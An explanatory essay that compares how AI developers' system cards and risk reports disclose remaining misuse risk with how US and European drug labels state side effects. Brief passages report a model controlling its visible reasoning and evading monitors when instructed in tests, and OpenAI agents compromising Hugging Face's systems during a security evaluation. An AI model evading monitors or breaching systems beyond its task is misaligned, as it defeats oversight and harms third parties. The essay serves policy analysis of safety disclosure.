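# How to disclose the remaining misuse risk of an AI model: lessons from drug safety labeling

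## What a model's documentation and a drug's label have to tell their readers

When a company releases a large AI model, it usually publishes a document that reports how the company tested the model, what protections it added and which problems remain. Developers mostly call this document a system card, but some call it a model card or model report. Part of it covers misuse risk, which is the chance and severity of harm from people who deliberately use the model to do damage, for example to make a biological weapon. Developers can seldom state this risk precisely, because their tests cover only some of the steps an attacker would need, their protections stop many attempts but not all, and there is no track record of catastrophic misuse from which to calculate a rate.

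Drug companies have dealt with a similar writing problem for much longer than AI developers have. A medicine can help most of the people who take it and badly hurt a few, and the company has to explain this on the label without scaring off patients who need the drug or reassuring those it endangers. Regulators have rewritten the rules for these labels more than once, and researchers have tested the wording on readers. AI developers could learn from that experience, as far as the comparison holds.

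On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published a typical example of a finding that falls between a clear yes and a clear no. In its *System Card* (2026) for two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company asked whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. It could not answer with full confidence. It chose to treat the model as able to give such help, applied protections to match, and judged the remaining catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible".

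A student who asks Fable 5.1 about viruses will not read a card of more than 200 pages. The student only needs to know that the model may refuse some biology questions because of their topic, whatever the reasons for asking. A vaccine company considering building on the model needs to know which of its legitimate tasks the protections will block, and whether its scientists can get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers with looser limits to organizations it has vetted. The company also has to decide whether to monitor how its own staff use the model, and the word "low" does little to help it decide. A regulator needs to know the tests behind that word, the grounds for believing that the protections hold, and the result that would have led Anthropic to choose a different word.

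Each of them can also judge the risk to be higher or lower than the evidence supports. Taking "not negligible" to mean that the product is a weapon is a false alarm, while taking "low" as permission to stop checking is complacency. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and outside experts need detailed reports of the evidence to avoid both excessive and insufficient caution.

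### Capability, uplift, safeguards and residual risk

Much of the confusion comes from running four ideas together.

A dangerous capability is something a model could do to contribute to serious harm if nothing restrained it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts a skill as dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Musheno compares the pathway to a ladder. A state weapons program, a criminal group and a lone novice each start with some rungs already in place, such as money, equipment or training, and the model adds a few more. It can explain how to enrich uranium, but it cannot supply the centrifuges. Whether the same capability brings an actor within reach of a weapon therefore depends on what that actor already has.

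Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools that person already has, usually an internet search. The cleanest way to measure it is a randomized trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one in a real laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone through five tasks that simulate how a biologist builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. All had internet access, and half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

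Few people in either group completed the three core tasks: 4 of 77 with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without (6.6%). But the AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, so the first result alone isn't enough to conclude that the models were no help. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. In a pooled analysis devised afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. These results are for models from mid-2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

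Results from written tests are much more alarming. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) likewise found that novices with AI did much better on written and computer-based biology problems. Its design may have understated the gain on one hard virology task, because the researchers gave the novices the key paper at the start. So if one developer reports a written test and another reports a laboratory trial, readers can get opposite impressions of similar models, even when both reports are accurate.

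A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to keep a model's capability from leading to harm. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic lists filters that check conversations as they happen, controls over who is exempt from those filters, rewards for people who report ways around them, plans for responding quickly when someone finds one, and security against theft of the model. Residual risk is the misuse risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

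A more capable model can have a lower residual risk than a weaker one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that model A, without safeguards, could correctly answer 90 of the 100 questions a poisoner would need to ask, but its filters block 99 of every 100 such questions. The poisoner gets about one useful answer from A. Model B can correctly answer only 30 of the questions, but anyone can download it and remove its refusals, so the poisoner gets all 30 answers.

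The arithmetic makes model A look a little safer than it is, because it assumes that the filters fail at random. A jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests to get past a model's defenses, could defeat A's filters completely, and then all 90 answers would count. A test of capability alone cannot show which of these situations a model is in. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are a real example. They are the same model, identical in every internal number, and differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them. One capability finding therefore covers both, but each needs its own statement of residual risk.

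In its summary of an earlier model, Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the version without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This describes the model's capability, but a hurried reader could think it describes the product on sale. Uplift also differs from risk, because skill is only one of the things an attacker lacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

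### What a system card contains

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 begins with a four-page summary and a short account of how Anthropic trained the model. The rest reports tests in seven areas: catastrophic risks, computer security, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts on its own, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's welfare, and general ability. Several of these areas cover misuse, so it is hard for a reader to find a single answer about it.

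In its pages on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic reports both expert ratings and automated test results. Specialists worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights on a par with a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. In automated tests, the model scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions where human experts averaged 0.221. Asked to design DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order, it met every criterion for only 1 of 10 dangerous viruses. Anthropic says it increasingly doubts that this last test reveals much about viruses that would work in reality, and plans to drop it.

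How to interpret each test result depends on which version of the model was tested. For several of these tests, Anthropic used an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse requests, because refusals would have hidden what the model can do. This is the right way to measure capability, but the scores are for a version that the public cannot use.

The wording also changes between pages. In the summary, Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model has the capability in question. In the detailed findings, it writes that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having the capability, and after the automated tests it writes only that this model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. A journalist using the summary and an official using the test results could both quote the card correctly and disagree about what Anthropic believes. For the full argument behind "low",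 Anthropic refers readers to a separate periodic risk report, in which it assesses all of its models together. The latest is from August 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's, is organized differently. It opens with a dated log of changes. On September 22, for instance, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. The card then gives an overview of the seven things OpenAI considers most important about the launch, starting with Astra having reached the company's "Critical" level for computer-attack capability. The tests come after the overview. OpenAI also published the overview as a separate web page, *Safety overview* (2026), for people who won't read the full card.

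Developers choose the order, scales and vocabulary of their system cards, and no regulator approves the wording before publication. McCaslin and colleagues found little consistency in the details that model documentation gives about dangerous-capability tests, and many documents left out basic facts about how the developer ran the tests.

### How a US prescription label is built

A drug company in the United States has far less freedom. The label here means the full text written for doctors and pharmacists, which runs many pages, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what goes in it and where. eCFR's *Requirements on content and format of labeling*, the online text of the federal rule, requires every newer label to follow one order: a summary called Highlights, a table of contents, and then the full information in 17 numbered sections. FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format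 of Labeling* (2006) introduced Highlights and the table of contents, more than five years after the agency first proposed the change.

Highlights must open with a fixed sentence stating that it does not include all the information needed to use the drug safely. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) also requires it to list recent major changes to the main safety and usage sections. Each entry stays there for at least a year, so a doctor who has prescribed the drug for a decade can quickly see what is new. Section numbers in Highlights direct readers to the relevant parts of the full text.

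The risk sections differ in how bad a harm has to be and in how sure FDA has to be of it.

- **Boxed warning.** FDA can require a box for certain serious warnings, particularly those that may involve death or serious injury. The evidence ordinarily has to come from patients, but serious poisoning in animals can suffice when there are no human data. The version in Highlights may run to 20 lines at most.
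- **Contraindications.** These are the situations in which nobody should take the drug, because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. The company may list only "known hazards and not theoretical possibilities". If there are none, it has to write "None".
- **Warnings and precautions.** Here the bar for evidence is lower. The company has to add a significant hazard as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", before anyone has proved that the drug is the cause. The section also takes in hazards that doctors would expect because similar drugs have them.
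- **Adverse reactions.** This is the long list of side effects. An event qualifies when there is some basis for believing that the drug caused it. Where the data allow, the company gives the rate among people on the drug next to the rate among people on a placebo or another treatment. Reactions that doctors and patients reported after the drug went on sale go in a separate list.
- **Drug abuse and dependence.** The company names the kinds of abuse that can occur, the harm they do and the patients most susceptible, relying mainly on human experience. Opioid painkillers are the familiar case.

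Claims in a drug's favor need stronger evidence than warnings about it. For most drugs, a company needs adequate and well-controlled studies to claim a benefit or to claim that its product is safer than a rival's. Reasonable evidence is enough to add a warning. A developer who applied the same principle to a system card would need stronger evidence to write "our safeguards reduce this risk to low" than to write "this model may help someone make a weapon".

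The rules also cover missing evidence, which is the norm in AI misuse. If the trials included too few people over 65 to show whether they respond differently, the company has to say so. If the trials included enough older people and found no difference, FDA supplies other standard wording, to the effect that greater sensitivity in some older individuals "cannot be ruled out". Readers can then tell a question that nobody has properly studied from one that researchers studied without finding a problem. For pregnancy, the company has to give the ordinary rates of birth defects and miscarriage in the United States as well as any risk from the drug. Readers need those ordinary rates to see what the drug adds, just as they need the internet-only group in an uplift trial to see what the model adds.

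The company writes the first draft of the label and submits it with its application to sell the drug. FDA reviews the text, negotiates over it and approves the final wording. FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) is meant to help both sides draft the most serious sections, though FDA notes that the guide binds neither the agency nor the public. After approval, the company must update the label whenever new information makes it inaccurate, false or misleading. Most substantial changes need FDA's consent first, but a company that needs to add or strengthen a warning can generally start using the new text as soon as it files it, while FDA reviews the change. Since 2007, FDA has also been able to order safety changes itself.

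In this scheme, a finding like Anthropic's would fit best under warnings and precautions, as a potential hazard, but even there FDA would expect some evidence linking the product to the harm. It could not be listed as an adverse reaction, because no one has been hurt, and it is too uncertain for a contraindication.

### The European leaflet and its frequency words

In Europe, medicines also come with a leaflet for the patient. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 27 studies, describes how European law first made this leaflet mandatory and later required companies to consult people from the groups who would use it. An official template fixes the contents, their order, the headings and much of the wording. Companies fill it in, and the regulator approves the result together with the medicine.

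The template is best known for its verbal descriptors, words that stand for a probability. European regulators tie each of them to a range:

| Word | Share of people taking the medicine who have the side effect | Usual wording in the leaflet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | may affect more than 1 in 10 people |
| Common | 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 | may affect up to 1 in 10 people |
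| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 | may affect up to 1 in 100 people |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 | may affect up to 1 in 1,000 people |
| Very rare | fewer than 1 in 10,000 | may affect up to 1 in 10,000 people |

A further category, "not known", covers side effects whose frequency nobody can estimate from the available data. However, Yang and colleagues cite an audit of 100 leaflets in which only 66% of frequently dispensed products used the recommended format.

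Even so, "rare" on a European leaflet has a definition that readers can look up and a denominator, the people who take the medicine. When Anthropic calls a catastrophic risk "low" in its summary of findings, it gives no range, and readers cannot tell whether the word refers to a year, the lifetime of the model or each person who tries. A number would be hard to defend, because side effect frequencies come from counting patients and no comparable count exists for AI-assisted biological attacks. "Not known" may be the closest match in the European scheme, though it would leave out everything Anthropic learned from its tests.

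### What developers could publish, and what is in dispute

Some argue that a developer should publish a capability level, a named grade such as OpenAI's High or Critical that a model receives when it reaches a predefined threshold. Others argue that it should publish a reasoned judgement of the remaining risk, as Anthropic does. Still others want every developer to publish a standard record of its test results, with a fuller version for regulators.

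The choice among these positions depends on four questions, and there is evidence from medicine on each. Do readers understand "low", "rare" and percentages as the writer meant them? Do prominent warnings change behavior as intended, and do they also deter people from using products that would have helped them? Can anyone measure misuse risk the way a drug company measures a side effect, when the harm depends on what a hostile person decides to do? If the first statement of risk is wrong, do reports of harm after release lead to a correction in time?

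## The case for publishing a capability level

A capability level reduces a developer's findings to a single grade. Someone who hears only that OpenAI graded GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for computer attacks has learned something important, and will probably remember it longer than any test score in the model's system card.

A capability level is brief, but its other advantages may matter more. A company that has already published what a Critical model can do, and how it will respond to having one, has less freedom to suit its wording to the launch than a company that picks the word "low" after seeing its results. Outsiders can also check a capability level. A government laboratory with access to a model can have it attack a test network and see whether it breaks in, but no test can show whether the remaining risk of catastrophe is low. And because the threshold stays the same while the models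 change, readers can compare this year's model with last year's.

### OpenAI's two levels

The grades come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which deals only with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The second version, dated April 15, 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. The original also had "low" and "medium", which is why some accounts still list four. OpenAI dropped the lower two because they had played no part in its decisions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the change, describes the remaining levels as "two clear thresholds" tied to specific commitments. In a separate document on legal compliance issued in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

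A High model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent, and it needs safeguards even while OpenAI is still developing it. The company sets both thresholds in three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering of a biological threat without human intervention |
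| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

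Astra is the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, "without human intervention", it can build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for many hardened systems that society depends on. It also reaches the threshold if, given only a general goal, it can plan a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened system is one with extra defenses.

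A model's grade does not fully determine its safeguards. For High models, OpenAI lists examples of suitable protections, but one critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". For Critical models, OpenAI had no safeguard standard as of April 2025, so it committed to halting development until it had one. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, and senior management can reject its advice. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker protections. It would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

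### Grading a model before the evidence is complete

In May 2025, Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 could help people acquire a biological weapon, using trials with human participants, expert probing, virology problems and attempts to evade DNA screening. The company could not rule out that the model helped enough to require a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), so it released Opus 4 with them. It released Claude Sonnet 4, covered in the same system card, under the lighter ASL-2 protections.

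ASL-3 is a grade for a model's protections. The capability threshold behind it was called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly assist" people with only a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, making or using such weapons. The same protections applied to models that had crossed the threshold and to models for which Anthropic had not ruled it out. The public could therefore learn from the ASL-3 label what Anthropic had done about Opus 4, but not how capable Anthropic believed it to be.

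Similar capability levels at different companies may not be comparable. Anthropic's CBRN-3 looks a lot like OpenAI's High level for biology, but OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic measured added harm against those of 2023. A model that offers little beyond the chatbots of 2023 could in principle be High at OpenAI and below CBRN-3 at Anthropic.

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months after Anthropic. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that its new web-browsing agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as High capability and switched on the safeguards for that level.

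OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra while the model was still in development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and promised to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model. By August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed Astra did meet it. OpenAI released Astra and published the system card on September 3.

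This is the best evidence that publishing a level can achieve what its supporters want. OpenAI published a warning nearly four weeks before it could publish a full card, and it also took burdensome precautions. Many Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the work it covered. The level was not the only reason for these steps, however. OpenAI was also reacting to an incident in which its agents, during a security evaluation, had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident did not involve Astra and had already led to a two-week pause in some training.

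### What "cannot rule out" asserts

"We cannot rule out that the model meets the threshold" means that the developer's tests have not made it confident enough that the model falls short.

The phrase does not indicate how likely the model is to meet the threshold. Suppose a developer rules out a threshold when it thinks the chance that the model meets it is below 5%, and declares the threshold met when it thinks the chance is above 90% (both numbers are invented). The developer would then use the same phrase for a model at 6% and a model at 85%. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a probability in these announcements, so readers could not tell whether the chance was low or high.

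A small probability can still justify safeguards. If *p* is the chance that the model has the capability, *L* the loss that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* their cost, the safeguards are worth having whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 100 times *C*, any chance above 1% is enough. A developer can therefore treat a model as High while thinking that it probably isn't. Readers who see "We are treating this model as High" learn what the developer decided, but little about whether the model has the capability.

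The phrase also leaves out why the developer is unsure. OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra because the model had performed so strongly in early tests. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI lacked conclusive evidence either way. Sometimes a developer is unsure because models now score so well on the tests that the results no longer distinguish one model from another. OpenAI also regards every capability test as a lower bound, since a determined attacker might get more out of the model than the testers did. On that view, a poor score never completely rules out a threshold.

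Readers who know drug labels may misread OpenAI's August warning. On those labels, "cannot be ruled out" can follow a reassuring result, as it does in FDA's standard wording for older patients, but OpenAI used almost the same words after an alarming result. A doctor or health official could easily mistake the warning for a formality. OpenAI could have prevented this with one more sentence giving its rough estimate of the probability and the tests that would settle the question.

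### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

"Meets the threshold" is a much stronger claim, and OpenAI gathered much stronger evidence for it. Astra first scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that the model's training data included some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

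OpenAI's security experts then set Astra to attack a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and hardened. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in 12 more hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a way to turn limited access into greater control.

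Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The threshold requires success in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI describes two hardened targets in detail. Whether Astra meets the definition depends on how many systems count as "many" and how much protection counts as "hardened". OpenAI's framework allows for this, because it bases the final decision on judgement about all the evidence as well as on test scores. The grade is therefore a judgement, although the word "meets" makes it sound like a measurement. Critical is a defensible grade given what Astra did to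 the browser and the operating system, and overstating the capability would be less dangerous than understating it.

The gap between the card's wording and its evidence is larger in biology. OpenAI introduces its findings by writing that Astra "reaches" the High level, but in the detailed pages it writes that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and that further laboratory studies may change the conclusion. Astra passed the High mark on three of four tests, two of which OpenAI may retire because models now score too well on them. It passed one of those two only after OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised its score from 63% to 90%. OpenAI therefore uses "reaches" both for a finding backed by working attacks and for a precaution it may withdraw.

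### The seven-point overview

Most people who look up Astra's safety will read OpenAI's one-page overview and not the card. OpenAI begins the overview with the bad news that Astra meets the Critical threshold. It explains in ordinary language that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This wording is slightly weaker than the official "without human intervention", but a non-specialist can understand it.

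Of the other six points, five are improvements or new protections. Astra is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, it behaves more as OpenAI intends, OpenAI monitors it for unauthorized actions, and it acts more safely in browsing and office work and in high-risk conversations. Only the fifth point is a decline. Astra can control its visible reasoning better than its predecessor, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when instructed to do so in tests.

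The overview doesn't state the residual risk. It describes Astra as "significantly more robust" than an older model, which is little help to readers who don't know how robust the older one was. OpenAI had published the figures two days earlier, in *Path to Astra*. In a test of attempts to jailbreak the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About one in twelve attempts therefore got past Astra's own refusals, although OpenAI ran this test without the filters that surround the public product.

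*Path to Astra* also contained the closest thing to an overall verdict, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Readers can learn from this that Astra met OpenAI's standard, but not how strict the standard is or how much risk remains when a model meets it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safeguards report should include an assessment of residual risk, but OpenAI publishes only a summary of that report and withholds details that might help attackers.

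The overview also leaves out the High grade for biology and the warning in *Path to Astra* that safety checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. A hospital's security team would need to know about that warning before relying on the model.

### An outside test

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, checked the cyber grade. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built. The network's design had gone through a security review, and the institute planted no way in, so the models had to find and exploit a route by themselves.

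GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had graded High, failed every run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

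The test is good evidence for the grade. A model below the Critical line never got through, and one above it got through every time the equipment worked, so the line seems to mark a real difference. The test also provides evidence about complete attacks on hardened targets, the half of the definition for which OpenAI's own evidence was thinner.

But the conditions favored the attacker. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the cyber safeguards, and it cautions that its results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. The test confirms what Astra can do but does not establish how much a criminal with an ordinary account could get from it.

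Some readers mainly need to know how capable a model is. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organizations to reassess their resilience now. This advice is sensible even if OpenAI's safeguards hold, because another developer could release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

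### Objections to a single grade

A capability level doesn't measure risk, and models at the same level can respond very differently to dangerous requests. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra High for biology. When it attacked them with the same prompts seeking the most dangerous kind of biological help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%, Luna 73.0% and Astra 98.2%. The comparison puts GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat its older models and left out the surrounding filters. Still, a reader who saw only the level would think the three models equally dangerous.

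The gap can be just as wide between two levels of access to one model. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals looser limits through a program called Daybreak Blue. When asked to write small attacks that prove a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, but its grade is Critical in both cases.

Defenders of capability levels can reply that a model keeps its capabilities even if its safeguards fail. Someone who stole Astra's weights could run the model without OpenAI's filters, account bans or monitoring, and the level describes what the model could do for that person. This is a good reason to publish the level, but not to publish it alone. The simplest remedy is to add a second line next to the level, describing the safeguards and how well they performed.

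Another objection is that capability rises gradually, while a grade changes in steps. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, scored 79.2% on a biology test where OpenAI's mark for High is 80%. The test has 60 questions, so the model missed the mark by less than one question. Nothing important changes at 80%, but a company has to draw a line somewhere because it either applies a safeguard or doesn't. OpenAI also avoids applying the marks mechanically. GPT-6 Sol and Luna each passed two of the four biology marks and missed two, and the company treated both as High. Publishing the scores next to the grade would show readers which models were close calls.

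The strongest objection is that a grade stops being informative once nearly every new model has it. In July 2025, High was a notable precaution for one product. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that by December OpenAI was assuming new models could reach it. In September 2026, the company treated even GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and cheapest model, as High for both biology and cybersecurity. Customers choosing among these models can no longer use the grade to tell them apart, and people who see the same warning everywhere may stop noticing it. Research on boxed warnings can help assess that danger.

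OpenAI could fairly answer that the grade exists to trigger safeguards, so every model that needs them should have it, even if that means all of them. Dropping "low" and "medium" fits that answer, since OpenAI kept only the grades that led to action. But a scale designed for decisions inside a company won't necessarily inform people outside it. For now, the Critical level still separates Astra from Sol and Luna in cybersecurity. If cheaper models reach Critical, as they did High, OpenAI will have no higher grade to give unless it adds one in the framework revision it promised in August.

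## The case for publishing a reasoned judgement of the remaining risk

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on a large number of contractor conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The models were equally capable with the filters on or off, so a published capability level would have been accurate throughout without revealing the problem. Readers learned of it from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company explains how well its safeguards worked and judges how much risk remains.

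No single finding can show how much risk remains. The chance of a catastrophe depends on how many people would attempt one, what they could do without the model, how much it would help them and how often the safeguards would stop them. A developer has to combine these factors to reach a judgement. Critics can do little with a rating of "low" except agree or disagree, but if the developer also publishes its reasoning, they can point to the step they think is wrong.

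In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi says they at first doubted that Anthropic's risk reports would be worth much. They changed their mind after the August report because Anthropic had volunteered so much about its own mistakes. For example, it admitted that it had again trained models on transcripts it had meant to exclude.

### What Anthropic has to publish

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets the rules for risk reports. Under version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

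The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. The February version of the policy required them to cover any internal model with significant extra risks of the kinds listed in the policy, including weapons. The July version narrows the requirement to extra risks from misaligned behavior or automated research. The reports would no longer have to cover an unreleased model that stood out only for its skill in biology, although someone could still steal it.

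For each threat, Anthropic has to describe how the harm could come about, the evidence about its models, how well the safeguards work, and the absolute risk that remains. It can't rate the absolute risk as low just because rivals' models are equally dangerous. Anthropic may still argue that its model adds little danger for that reason, but if the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks and report any notable departures from the practices it described last time.

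The company may withhold material to obey the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or avoid helping attackers. It must disclose each redaction and tries to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so some of them could object if the public version were misleading.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. A drug company also drafts its own label, but the FDA approves the final wording.

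Anthropic hopes to make outside review a regular practice. The policy requires a review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so heavy that outsiders can't judge the conclusion. A model could therefore reach any level of biological capability without triggering a required review. The Trust can also request a review, but thezvi notes that it didn't request one for the August report.

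### Why the company moved away from fixed levels

Anthropic's earlier policies made if-then promises that tied protections such as ASL-3 to capability thresholds. When it announced version 3 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

In biology, Anthropic's main example, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, developers have released more powerful models. A developer in this position can say little about whether a model has reached a capability level except that it "cannot rule it out". In a longer document, it can explain the evidence for and against.

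Anthropic's other reason was its fear that one company could not build the protections it had sketched for the higher levels. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organization, described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. It now separates the steps it will take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry.

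A company could publish risk reports and keep fixed levels as well, so a skeptic's reasonable complaint that Anthropic dropped its hardest promises before they came due is not an argument against the reports. Anthropic itself still uses capability thresholds to decide which threats need stronger protections.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Two of those thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. One of them, CB-1, covers existing weapons, and a model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use them. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cross this threshold.

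Anthropic has changed the definition of CB-2, which covers new weapons. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), issued in February, a model crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, to make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May 26, a model crosses it only if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier.

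Anthropic explains the new test with an imaginary team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. With only the best AI models of 2023, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design, test, produce and spread a new agent. A newer model crosses CB-2 if it lets the team do all of this without the specialist.

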